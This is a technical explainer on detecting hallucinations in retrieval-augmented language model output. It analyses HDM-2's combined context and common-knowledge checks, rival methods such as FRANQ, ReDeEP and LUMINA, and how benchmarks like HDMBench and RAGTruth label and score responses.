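In May 2025 the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, who was born in Chicago, as Pope Leo XIV. The observer, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, came out in September 2024, so its training data can't include the election. A probe may well flag "Pope Leo XIV was born in Chicago", even though it is true. The probe has no better basis for judging "Pope Leo XIV was born in Boston", so any difference between the two scores would come from vague associations. The outdated claim "Francis is the current pope" will probably pass, like the answer about the Tokyo Olympics.

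The convergence hypothesis doesn't solve this problem, since Huh and colleagues accept that two models can't reach the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. Retraining the probe on recent sentences doesn't help much either, because such a small classifier can learn to use Qwen's knowledge but can't store recent facts itself. The developer has to update the observer and then fit a new probe. For the Grounding Probe, Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that computing the new hidden states takes less than an hour per model, with an additional search for the best layer if the model's design is unfamiliar.

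### A misconception common in the training data

"Paris is in France" is true, widely believed and familiar in wording, so a probe trained on sentences like it could be using any of these properties. "Bats are blind" is also widely believed and familiar, but it is false. The limitations section of *Probing the Geometry of Truth* warns that truth probes may not measure truth, because pre-training consists largely of imitating text that people wrote. If so, the probe's verdict on "Bats are blind" depends on whether the observer model has learned that bats can see.

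Convergence would make an observer model less useful, because it catches the most errors when its own are independent of the generator's. Suppose a generator writes ten false sentences. An observer that misses 10% of false sentences at random would miss one on average, but if both models had learned the same myths, it might miss eight. Usama and Chang's results give some reason for concern, since hidden states were most similar when both models answered wrongly (CKA of 0.959, compared with 0.897 when both were right). Similar states don't prove that the models made the same mistake, so a direct test would compare which false claims each one accepts.

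### A rare but true fact

A probe that responds to familiarity will flag the population of a small village even when the number is correct. The same may happen if the probe responds to what the observer model has learned, because a small model has probably never learned the number. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states predicted correctness on obscure facts 2.5 points worse than prompt features did.

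*Revealing economic facts* (2025) has more encouraging results. A linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated statistics about places and companies more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. But estimating a statistic is easier than judging whether a stated figure is correct. If hidden states suggest that a village has roughly 800 people, that estimate could be used to reject a claim of 50,000, but not to decide between 812 and 840.

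A larger observer should have learned more rare facts. The Grounding Probe gained only 0.015 in AUROC between its smallest and largest observers, but its evidence was always in the input, so that result is a poor guide to how much size helps with rare facts. A probe with only two classes also can't separate claims that are probably false from claims the observer never learned about. Poulis and colleagues mention a proposal by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) to replace the two classes with several. With a separate class for claims the observer can't judge, a detector could search for the village's population instead of labeling it a hallucination.

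## What happens when the two checks are combined or disagree?

Paudel and colleagues state in their announcement that HDM-2 counts a response as valid if it passes either check and as a hallucination if it fails both. The software applies this rule to each sentence rather than to the whole response. With the kettle's product page as the context, there are four possible outcomes.

| Context check | Common-knowledge check | Verdict | Example |
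|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Not a hallucination | "Stainless steel resists rust." (The page also has this.) |
| Pass | Fail | Not a hallucination | "The steel body contains no iron." (The page has this wrong.) |
| Fail | Pass | Not a hallucination | "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." |
| Fail | Fail | Hallucination | "On a high mountain water boils at a higher temperature." |

In the first two rows, HDM-2 skips the common-knowledge check because the result couldn't change the verdict. If there are no supplied documents, the verdict depends only on the common-knowledge check.

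### The effect on error rates

Suppose each check catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, and the two checks make mistakes independently. Both checks then flag 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of errors and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of sound claims. The table applies these rates to 10,000 claims, of which 150 (1.5%) are errors, the same share as in GPT-5's answers about the GDPR.

| Rule | Errors caught (of 150) | False alarms | Precision |
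|---|---|---|---|
| Use one check alone | 120 | 985 | 0.11 |
| Flag if both checks fail (HDM-2) | 96 | 99 | 0.49 |
| Flag if either check fails | 144 | 1,872 | 0.07 |

HDM-2's rule misses 24 errors that would otherwise be caught, but it avoids almost 900 false alarms. This is worthwhile if reviewers would otherwise stop reading the flags, but not if a single missed error would cause serious harm.

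In practice, the two checks' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. HDM-2's checks share a base model and some training data, so the same odd wording or bad label can cause errors in both. If each check flags a share *a* of a group of sentences, and the correlation between their flags is *ρ*, both flag a share *a*² + *ρa*(1 − *a*). With a correlation of 0.5, requiring both flags catches 72% of errors, slightly more than before, because the two checks now tend to miss the same ones. But false alarms rise from 1% to 5.5%. On the 10,000 claims, that means 542 false alarms and a precision of 0.17, which removes most of the benefit of combining the checks.

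The calculation also assumes that both checks can judge every sentence. The context check should flag the sentence about water at sea level every time, since the page doesn't mention it. Only the common-knowledge check can prevent a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate for such sentences is 10%, not 1%. Common knowledge doesn't cover a particular shop's return period, so the probe can't reliably judge "Return within 60 days". If it flags half of all statements about unfamiliar shop policies, the rule catches 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of wrong return periods.

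The HDM-2 paper's results tables cover each check separately. The context check caught 83% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth, and the common-knowledge check probably caught about 55% of the hallucinated sentences in HDMBench. If both rates held for the same sentences and the misses were independent, a rule that requires both checks to flag a sentence would catch about 46% of errors. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different datasets, and one counts answers while the other counts sentences.

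### The transport-grants example

In the announcement's worked example, a user asks for a summary of US transport grants in the first quarter of 2025. The context describes $1.2 billion in grants from the Department of Transportation (DOT). The largest, $200 million, went to the New Horizons Bridge Project, and the funding priorities emphasised sustainability. Paudel and colleagues ran HDM-2 on a five-sentence response, shortened here.

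| Sentence | In the context? | HDM-2's output |
|---|---|---|
| The DOT awarded $1.2 billion for infrastructure upgrades. | Yes | Not flagged |
| The US has over 600,000 bridges, many of them over 50 years old. | No | Not flagged |
| For updates, visit the DOT's grants portal. | No | Flagged, 0.77 |
| Since 2022, the DOT has directed more grants to green transit under its Climate Action Plan. | No | Not flagged |
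| The New Horizons project received $500 million, the second-largest such grant in DOT history. | No, the context gives $200 million | Flagged, 1.00 |

The rule correctly handles the sentence about bridges, which is true and easy to look up but which a context check alone would probably have flagged. HDM-2 also flags the wrong grant amount, with the highest possible score. The flag on the portal is a false alarm, since the referral is harmless.

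The sentence about green transit is more troubling. The context mentions sustainability as a priority in one quarter, but it doesn't mention a trend since 2022 or a Climate Action Plan. The printed output lists only sentences that failed both checks, so we can't tell which check cleared this one. Either the context check accepted a loose match with "sustainability", or the common-knowledge check accepted a detailed claim about policy history that few people could confirm from memory.

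AIMon's documentation has an example that shows the scores from both checks. The context is a short biography of the programmer and investor Paul Graham, and the response has two sentences:

- The claim that he began programming on an IBM 1401 computer in 9th grade scores 0.88 on the context check and 0.67 on what appears to be the common-knowledge check.
- The claim that he writes essays and shares his thoughts on technology and startups scores 0.96 and 0.26.

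HDM-2 clears both. For the essays, the second check corrects a mistake by the first, since the biography already describes an essayist with a blog. The claim about 9th grade isn't in the biography, and few people would know it. HDM-2 would have flagged this claim, which scored 0.67, at the threshold of 0.5 that the same page recommends in most cases, so this run must have used a higher one.

### Enterprise-specific claims in practice

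The announcement's hospital example includes the claim that the hospital has led regional trial enrolments since 2020. Like the green transit claim about the DOT, it describes what an organisation has done since a certain year and has no support in the context. HDM-2 clears the DOT claim but flags the hospital claim with a score of 0.79.

This may be because Qwen's training data contained a lot about the DOT and little or nothing about this hospital. If so, the flag only indicates that the model lacks information about the claim, which could be true or false.

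Changing the threshold doesn't help much. The harmless referral to the portal scores 0.77 and the hospital claim 0.79, so only a threshold within that gap of about 0.02 would separate them. With a threshold of 0.8, HDM-2 would flag neither.

The simplest remedy is to add the hospital's enrolment records to the context. Where that isn't possible, AIMon offers an enterprise version that can draw on a company's own knowledge. In the announcement's flowchart, a sentence also passes if it agrees with enterprise knowledge. Each additional way to pass lets more errors through. If three independent checks each catch 80% of errors, all three would flag only 51% of them.

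### When the document has the newer fact

The rule is weakest when a sentence contradicts the context but agrees with what the observer model learned in training. Suppose a newspaper's assistant receives an article about the election of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025 and writes, "The current pope is Francis." The context check should flag the sentence, but the common-knowledge check will probably pass it, because Qwen was trained before the election. HDM-2 then doesn't count the sentence as a hallucination, because it passed one of the checks.

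The pass-either rule conflicts with Paudel and colleagues' premise that the context comes first, because a claim can pass on the support of the older source even when the newer one contradicts it.

A model that ignores the article and answers from memory will usually give the same outdated answer that an observer trained on similar text has learned.

The common-knowledge check may have some protection if its input includes the context as well as the sentence. A frozen Qwen is unlikely to know the size of the New Horizons grant, yet the wrong amount scored 1.00. The hospital claim's score also changed when AIMon altered the prompt and the greetings around the claim. Both results suggest that the check uses more than the sentence alone, although the claim about the second-largest grant in DOT history could have seemed suspicious even without the context. None of AIMon's examples shows whether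 this protection works, because in each one common knowledge also fails to support the sentence that contradicts the context.

How often models answer from memory instead of the supplied documents depends heavily on the documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier results that seem incompatible. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in a passage and found that models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a different answer, and models followed the context 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, since a passage with one swapped name is less convincing than a coherent one.

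*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It uses about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, each paired with a passage that a language model wrote to support a false answer. For a question about why a branch floats, the passage explains at length that wood is magnetic. The model is instructed to use only the passage, so "Wood is magnetic" counts as correct. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage, but when given the passages, it chose the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time. People found the supported answer for 95% of a sample of the questions.

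If most of GPT-4o's other answers were real-world facts such as "Wood is buoyant", they would fail a context check but pass a common-knowledge check, and HDM-2's rule would not flag them as hallucinations. Many readers would welcome that result. But the test covers only models up to September 2024, and its passages contradict basic science, which is a good reason for a model not to rely on them. That reason doesn't apply to a passage such as an updated returns policy.

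Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) find in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to its context.

Documents can also contradict each other, for instance if a search returns both the old and new versions of the shop's returns page. MiniCheck keeps the highest support score across documents, so it would accept both 30 days and 60. The system from Yu and colleagues initially rejects a claim if any passage contradicts it, so it would at first reject both. Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" when documents disagreed. GPT-4 models did so in about 89% of cases and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models in about 6%. The same instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on consistent documents from 90% to 85%.

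### When the document is wrong

If the assistant repeats the kettle page's false statement about iron, the sentence passes the context check and never reaches the probe, which might well have caught the error. A bad document can still mislead newer models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that depend on its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible context conflicted with that knowledge.

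Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a method called FRANQ that can doubt a supported claim. They argue that a true statement isn't a hallucination merely because the documents omit it, and they estimate the probability that a claim *c* is true:

*P*(true) = *P*(faithful) × *P*(true | faithful) + *P*(unfaithful) × *P*(true | unfaithful)

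FRANQ uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that the claim is faithful. The other estimates come from the model that wrote the answer. For long answers, FRANQ uses the probabilities that this model assigns to the claim's words with and without the documents in its input. A calibration step turns both into estimates of how likely the claim is to be true.

For the sentence about iron, suppose *P*(faithful) is 0.95, *P*(true | faithful) is 0.2 and *P*(true | unfaithful) is 0.1. The probability that the sentence is true is then 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.20, so FRANQ would flag a sentence that HDM-2 passes.

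To test this situation, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages for four sets of short questions. They measured how well each score picked out wrong answers, where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0. The entailment model alone scored −0.03, so agreement with the documents did not indicate whether an answer was true. The answering model's probability without the documents scored 0.41, and FRANQ scored 0.48. A standard classifier given FRANQ's three inputs scored 0.47, which suggests that the inputs matter more than the formula that combines them. The team also chose one of FRANQ's components because it worked best in this setting.

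Combining the estimates added less when the passages were uncorrupted. On Llama 3B, FRANQ scored 0.54 and semantic entropy alone scored 0.53. But replacing the faithfulness probability with a yes-or-no verdict consistently made FRANQ worse, which is evidence against hard rules like HDM-2's.

FRANQ can still give a high score to an outdated claim about the pope, because its "unfaithful" category covers both claims the documents contradict and claims they don't mention. If *P*(faithful) is 0.05, *P*(true | faithful) is 0.5 and *P*(true | unfaithful) is 0.9, "The current pope is Francis" gets a score of 0.88. FRANQ also needs access to the model's token probabilities, and it adds about 1.7 seconds to an answer that takes 2.2 seconds.

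### Measuring which source the model used

A detector can also estimate whether a model took its words from the documents or from memory. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, do this with two parts of each layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the documents. Feed-forward networks process each token separately, and researchers believe they store much of a model's factual knowledge. ReDeEP computes two scores for each token of the answer:

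1. The context score *E* measures how closely the token's hidden state matches those of the document tokens that a head attends to most. It uses cosine similarity.
2. The memory score *P* measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. ReDeEP converts the hidden states before and after the network into word probabilities and computes the distance between them.

The hallucination score sums *P* over selected networks and *E* over selected heads, multiplies each sum by its own weight, and subtracts the second result from the first. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of 1,024 heads had higher context scores on sound answers than on hallucinated ones.

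*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory switched roles after a slight change in how much context and memory conflicted. A set of heads chosen on one dataset may therefore fail on another.

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) computes both scores without choosing attention heads. For the context score *E*, it replaces the documents with random ones and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A large change means the model was using the documents, so *E* is high. For the memory score *I*, it measures how late in the layers the model settles on its prediction. The hallucination score for a token is 0.5*I* − 0.5*E*, and the score for an answer is the average over its tokens.

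They also tested whether the scores measure what they should. For all four models, the context score was higher and the memory score was lower when the model had documents than when it had none. The table gives the scores' AUROCs on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, another set of answers based on documents. It also includes a simpler measure, the average entropy of the model's predictions.

| Model | ReDeEP, RAGTruth | LUMINA, RAGTruth | ReDeEP, HalluRAG | LUMINA, HalluRAG | Entropy, HalluRAG |
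|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | – | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

LUMINA beats ReDeEP by a small margin on RAGTruth and a large one on HalluRAG, but for one of the three models, entropy alone does nearly as well as LUMINA on HalluRAG. Unlike HDM-2, LUMINA needs no labelled training examples.

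Yeh and colleagues report that LUMINA also works when one model processes another's answers, which would allow its use with closed models. In the formulas, however, both scores at a given position depend on the text before it, not on the token written there. If one answer said "Return within 30 days" and another said "Return within 60 days", the model processing them would give "30" and "60" identical scores, and the scores could differ only at later tokens.

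Neither method can replace a common-knowledge check, because where a statement came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Both should flag the outdated claim about the pope, which came from memory. They may also flag the true sentence about water at sea level, and they should pass the false sentence about iron, which came from the page. Sun and colleagues restrict ReDeEP to cases where the documents are accurate, and Yeh and colleagues also assume this. When Yeh and colleagues removed up to 30% of the sentences from the documents and made the random documents more similar to the originals, performance was stable for three models but fell noticeably for Llama 2 13B.

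Developers may also be able to prevent some of these conflicts. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a single direction in models' hidden states that controls the choice between context and memory. Shifting the hidden states along this direction made models from four families use the supplied information more. That would help with the article about the pope, but would presumably also make the assistant more likely to repeat the page's mistake about iron.

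### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair for outdated facts is to send only unsupported sentences to the common-knowledge check and to flag contradicted ones at once.

| Context check | Common-knowledge check passes | Common-knowledge check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Unsupported | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Contradicted | Flagged | Flagged |

Suppose an assistant writes 100 outdated sentences that the documents contradict. The context check flags 80 of them, and the probe clears 90% of the sentences it receives. HDM-2's present rule sends all 80 to the probe, so only eight stay flagged. If a separate model correctly classifies 90% of the 80 as contradictions, the new rule flags those 72 directly and sends the other eight to the probe, which flags about one more, for a total of about 73.

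HDM-2 would need a context check that separates contradicted sentences from unsupported ones. Its training labels don't make this distinction, but HaluGate already makes it with an entailment model. According to vLLM, this step typically takes 18 milliseconds, so speed is not a serious obstacle. The main drawback is that when the document is wrong, the new rule flags correct sentences that contradict it. For example, it would flag the assistant's correct statement that the steel contains iron, which the pass-either rule would probably clear.

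A detector can instead report both results and leave the decision to the application. A reviewer who sees "contradicts the article, agrees with general knowledge" has good reason to check the dates. HDM-2 provides most of the necessary information. AIMon's software package can show words in blue if they failed the context check but passed the common-knowledge check. But its adjusted severity score drops to zero when every candidate sentence passes the common-knowledge check, so an application that uses only this score would miss the outdated claim about the pope. Showing both results also creates more work for reviewers or requires a policy for each combination. HaluGate lets developers choose whether to block an answer, add a warning or only record the problem.

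The choice of source can also depend on the task. The user in the transport example asked for a summary, so even the true sentence about 600,000 bridges arguably doesn't belong in the response. Paudel and colleagues let users switch off either check, so a summarising tool could run only the context check. For open questions, where documents are only a starting point, both checks make sense.

One setting per task is too coarse for the kettle shop, however, because a customer may ask about returns and steel in the same message, and the product page should take precedence only on returns. The shop would have to decide which source takes precedence for each claim. That requires a step that sorts claims by subject, which HDM-2 does not have.

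## How are benchmark responses labelled and scored as whole documents?

To measure a detector's errors by type of claim, researchers need test responses in which every sentence is labelled with its source of support. RAGTruth's labels cover only agreement with the context, and TruthfulQA covers only popular misconceptions. AIMon therefore built HDMBench, a dataset with claims about the context and claims of common knowledge in the same responses.

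### How AIMon made HDMBench

Paudel and colleagues made the dataset in four steps:

1. *Contexts.* They collected about 50,000 documents. These included RAGTruth passages, support tickets, web pages and passages from a private dataset. They also used questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, as if they were documents.
2. *Questions.* Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote questions about each context. Some asked for details, some for a summary, and some imitated what a person might type into a search box. A quarter of the prompts added a condition on the answer, for instance that the question shouldn't have a very clear one.
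3. *Answers.* Several open-weight models answered the questions. In what the paper calls "a substantial percent" of cases, the prompt told the model to hallucinate subtly or to mention common knowledge.
4. *Labels.* DeepSeek R1 divided its confidence for each sentence among three labels: supported by the context, supported by general knowledge, and hallucination. It also gave reasons and marked the relevant phrases. People checked a subset.

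Paudel and colleagues' main text mentions eight answering models, the smallest with 2 billion parameters, but their appendix lists six, none smaller than 7 billion. They don't report how many labels people checked, how often those people agreed with R1, or what share of the answers came from prompts that asked for hallucinations.

That share matters because errors written on request can be much easier to detect. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that a fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model was told to write false answers. The same kind of detector had an F1 of 67.1% on RAGTruth's question answering and 66.3% on TRIVIA+, the paper's own benchmark. The errors in both of these datasets arose without such instructions.

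HDMBench as a whole is clearly harder than HaluEval. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) independently tested HDM-2 on HDMBench and got an AUROC of 0.750 for tokens and 0.696 for whole responses. They describe the benchmark's hallucinations as natural, but only some are, and others were produced on request. A detector could do well on the requested errors and badly on the natural ones, and a single score wouldn't show the difference.

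R1's labels are another source of uncertainty. A leading language model's labels for the TRIVIA+ responses matched the human labels only 74.9% of the time. One prompted detector had an F1 of 92.9% against the model's labels but 69.2% against the human ones. The detector's prompt was an extended version of the one used to produce the model's labels, so the detector and the labelling model probably made many of the same mistakes, and scoring against the model's labels counted those mistakes as correct.

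HDM-2 is a different model from R1, so the overlap should be smaller, but HDM-2 could have learned R1's labelling patterns because Paudel and colleagues trained it on R1's labels. GPT-4o was not trained on those labels, so part of HDM-2's lead over GPT-4o on HDMBench may be agreement with R1. Label errors can also lower scores. In the TRIVIA+ experiments, randomly flipping 15% of the labels reduced a prompted judge's F1 from 69.4% to 60.9%.

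### What a common-knowledge score on HDMBench measures

The hallucination label covers several kinds of sentence that need different checks. The examples below show how the three labels would probably apply to sentences from the kettle assistant.

| Sentence | Probable label | Could general knowledge settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." | Supported by general knowledge | Yes |
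| "On a high mountain water boils at a higher temperature." | Hallucination | Yes |
| "You can return the kettle within 60 days." | Hallucination | No |
| "Our staff get a 20% discount." (true, but not on the page) | Hallucination | No |

The labels don't distinguish a claim that contradicts common knowledge from an invented detail that nobody outside the shop could check. Some of the prompts required the models to begin by expressing willingness to help, but there is no label for courtesies, so R1 had to assign "Happy to help!" to one of the three classes.

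A common-knowledge score on HDMBench therefore measures how well a detector separates sentences that R1 labelled as generally known from those it labelled as unsupported. That is a reasonable target for a company that wants to flag anything unsupported, but the score doesn't measure how well the detector recognises false statements about the world.

Suppose that of 100 hallucinated sentences, 30 contradict common knowledge and 70 contain invented details. One detector catches 90% of the contradictions and 40% of the inventions, or 27 + 28 = 55 sentences. Another catches 20% of the contradictions and 70% of the inventions, or 6 + 49 = 55 sentences. Both have a recall of 55%, which is probably about what HDM-2 had on this dataset, even though the first encodes a good deal of world knowledge and the second mostly flags whatever is unfamiliar.

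The comparison with GPT-4o makes the task even less clear. GPT-4o's prompt included the context and the full response, so it could have caught "60 days" by reading the product page. Paudel and colleagues also don't specify whether the common-knowledge test included sentences supported by the context.

### From sentence scores to one verdict

Many benchmarks give one label to a whole response, so a detector that scores sentences or tokens needs a rule for combining them. AIMon's hospital example shows how much the rule matters. HDM-2 flagged two of the response's eight sentences, with scores of 0.918 and 1.000. AIMon doesn't print scores for the other six, so suppose each is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5 throughout.

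| Rule | Calculation | Result | Hallucinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged sentence | 2 flagged | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum | Highest of the eight | 1.00 | Yes |
| Mean | (0.918 + 1.000 + 6 × 0.1) / 8 | 0.31 | No |
| Share flagged | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | No |
| Separate whole-response output | Printed severity | 0.95 | Yes |

The first two rules always agree if they use the same threshold, but the maximum can also be used to rank responses, which AUROC requires. Ridder and colleagues used the maximum token score for this reason. The mean and the share measure how much of the response is bad. This response would pass under either, although it reports the hospital's largest trial as more than twice its actual size.

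Human labels usually follow the strict rule. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a RAGTruth answer as hallucinated if the annotators marked even one span, whatever its type or severity. TRIVIA+ labels each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and gives the response the strictest of its sentence labels. If the human labels follow this rule but the detector averages its sentence scores, it will lose points on long responses with one error. For example, if it scores one sentence at 1.0 and 19 at 0.1, the mean is 0.145.

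The effect of a rule for combining sentence scores, such as taking the maximum, depends on whether high scores mean "correct" or "hallucinated". *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) compares several such rules and finds that the maximum works poorly when a response mixes correct and hallucinated sentences. The harmonic mean worked best on those responses, with an F1 of 0.81. This makes sense if high scores mean "correct", because the maximum then reflects only the best sentence, while a single low score pulls the harmonic mean down.

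The best unit can also change with the task. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores a response by its least confident short span of text, using the probabilities the model assigned to its words. The paper compares this with averaging the confidence within each sentence and using the lowest average. On RAGTruth, the span method had the higher AUROC for question answering (0.624, compared with 0.537), while the sentence method had the higher AUROC for data-to-text (0.604, compared with 0.487). Most of these scores are close to chance, but the reversal is a good reason to test a rule on each new task before relying on it.

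### Longer responses collect more false alarms

Under the "any flagged sentence" rule, each additional sentence is another opportunity for a mistake. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of sound sentences, independently of each other, then the share of sound *n*-sentence responses that it flags is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 2%, this gives:

| Sentences in a sound response | Chance of a false alarm |
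|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in a few oddly worded responses, fewer responses are affected. For 20-sentence responses, the share with at least one false flag could range from 2%, if every affected response has all its sentences flagged, to 40%, if no response has more than one false flag.

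To flag only 5% of error-free 20-sentence responses, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per sentence, again assuming independence. A developer could instead require two flagged sentences, which lowers the share of error-free responses flagged from 33% to 6%, but this would also miss more errors. If a 20-sentence response contains one error and the detector catches 80% of errors, it would flag the response 86% of the time when one flagged sentence is enough, but only 27% of the time when two are required.

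Errors accumulate in the same way, so long responses really are more likely to contain one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that for one model's answers in RAGTruth, the hallucination rate rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Differences between tasks may explain some of this increase, since RAGTruth's data-to-text answers contain errors much more often than its other answers.

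This can make a detector appear competent even if it ignores the content of the responses. Suppose half of a test set consists of 5-sentence responses, 27% of them hallucinated, and the other half of 20-sentence responses, 85% of them hallucinated. A program that flags each sentence at random with a probability of 10% would flag at least one sentence in 41% of the short responses and 88% of the long ones. If one flagged sentence is enough to flag the whole response, the program's balanced accuracy on responses would be 64% and its F1 71%.

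Length is a strong clue to errors in real data too. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), using the number of tokens in an answer to detect errors gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for a Llama model and 0.69 for a Mistral model, over three question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy, which takes far more computation, reached 0.77 and 0.73. A response-level score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline that uses length alone, or separate results for short and long responses.

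The unit being labelled also affects how common hallucinations appear to be. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) turns 1,350 RAGTruth answers into networks of concepts and links between them. Half of the answers contain a hallucination, but only 7.6% of the concepts and 7.4% of the links are part of one. These rates differ even though the text is the same, so F1 scores for answers and for concepts aren't comparable.

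### HDM-2's severity scores

AIMon's software package returns a "hallucination severity" between 0 and 1 for the whole response, and an adjusted version that drops to 0 when every candidate sentence passes the common-knowledge check. AIMon doesn't publish a formula for either score, but its examples rule out some possible formulas.

| Response | Scores of the two flagged sentences | Printed severity |
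|---|---|---|
| Hospital trials, with greetings | 0.918 and 1.000 | 0.953 |
| Transport grants | 0.773 and 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Hospital trials, without greetings | 0.793 and 1.000 | 0.996 |

The simplest explanation for the severity is that the context module scores the whole response directly, and the software replaces this score with 0 if the common-knowledge check clears every candidate. The severity is not the maximum flagged score, which is 1.000 in every row, or the mean flagged score, because the response with the highest mean has the lowest severity. Removing the greetings may have raised the hospital's severity because a smaller share of the response was then harmless.

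If this explanation is right, a small change in one sentence's score can make the adjusted severity jump. Suppose the kettle answer has a severity of 0.9 and its only candidates are the two sentences about water. The adjusted severity is 0 when both pass the common-knowledge check, but it becomes 0.9 if the score for the mountain sentence rises from just below the threshold to just above it. A team that plots average severity over time could mistake a few such jumps for a change in the quality of the answers.

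AIMon's online service seems to average the sentence scores instead of taking the maximum. In the AIMon documentation's example about Paul Graham, the two sentences score 0.66796875 and 0.259765625, and the overall score is exactly their mean, 0.4638671875. The documentation calls a score of 0.4 to 0.5 borderline, 0.5 to 0.7 a mild hallucination and anything higher a strong one. The response is therefore borderline and passes, but with the maximum it would have scored 0.67 and counted as a mild hallucination.

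The names "mild" and "strong" are also misleading because they suggest severity, while the documentation describes the score as a probability. A detector could score a trivial error, such as a wrong colour for the kettle, at 0.95 and a dangerous one, such as a wrong voltage, at 0.55. Ranking errors by potential harm requires a separate judgement of their consequences.

### Two sets of published figures

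AIMon publishes two sets of results for HDM-2. One set is in the paper and in Paudel and colleagues' announcement, and the other is in the model card and the documentation. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Source | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Paper | 87.0 | 83.1 | 85.0 |
| RAGTruth | Model card | 85 | 81 | 83 |
| TruthfulQA | Paper | 78.8 | 91.1 | 83.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Model card | 82 | 78 | 80 |
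| HDMBench | Paper (common-knowledge check) | 74.8 | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| HDMBench | Model card | 87 | 84 | 85.5 |

The card's F1 is two to four points lower on RAGTruth and TruthfulQA, but about 12 points higher on HDMBench. A different version of the model or a different threshold could explain the small gaps. On TruthfulQA, the card has higher precision and lower recall, as we would expect from a stricter threshold.

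Neither explanation fits the HDMBench gap well. The figures for GPT-4o suggest that about 42% of the sentences in the paper's common-knowledge test were hallucinated. If the share was the same in the card's test, the card's reported precision and recall would imply a false-alarm rate of about 9% and a balanced accuracy of about 87%, compared with 71.7% in the paper. The card may therefore describe a different task, such as judging whole responses or using both checks together. Ridder and colleagues measured a response-level AUROC of 0.696, which gives little support to the higher figures, although they may not have used the common-knowledge check.

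Until AIMon explains the difference, the paper's figures are safer to cite because the paper describes the task and the data split.

### Why scores from different benchmarks do not compare

Even a fully documented score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together. Belikova and Rykov identify three properties of a benchmark that affect it:

- *Provenance* is how the errors came about. They can be natural, synthetic (someone inserted or requested them), or semi-natural, where a model makes real mistakes in conditions chosen to provoke them.
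- *Typology* is the set of labels. A yes-or-no label treats a contradiction and a harmless addition alike.
- *Granularity* is the unit that people label and detectors predict, such as a word, a claim or a whole response.

The table applies their scheme to four benchmarks. The entries for HDMBench and TRIVIA+ are inferences from how their creators made them.

| Benchmark | Provenance | Labels | Unit |
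|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Natural | Conflict or baseless, each evident or subtle | Span |
| HaluEval | Synthetic | Hallucinated or not | Response |
| TRIVIA+ | Semi-natural | Four, reduced to two | Sentence, then response |
| HDMBench | Mixed | Context, general knowledge or hallucination | Sentence and phrase |

TRIVIA+ calls its errors organic, and models did make them without being told to. But to find more hallucinations, the dataset includes only questions on which one model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer. The resulting hallucination rate of 35% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

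A detector's measured performance can change greatly when only the labels change. *The Illusion of Progress* tests detectors against labels from ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and against labels from a language model that judges whether each answer is wrong. On one set of questions answered by a Mistral model, a detector called eRank had an AUROC of 0.925 with the ROUGE labels and 0.678 with the language model's. ROUGE gives low scores to nearly all answers over 100 tokens, right or wrong, and eRank's scores rise with length, so eRank matched the ROUGE labels partly because both tend to mark long answers as wrong.

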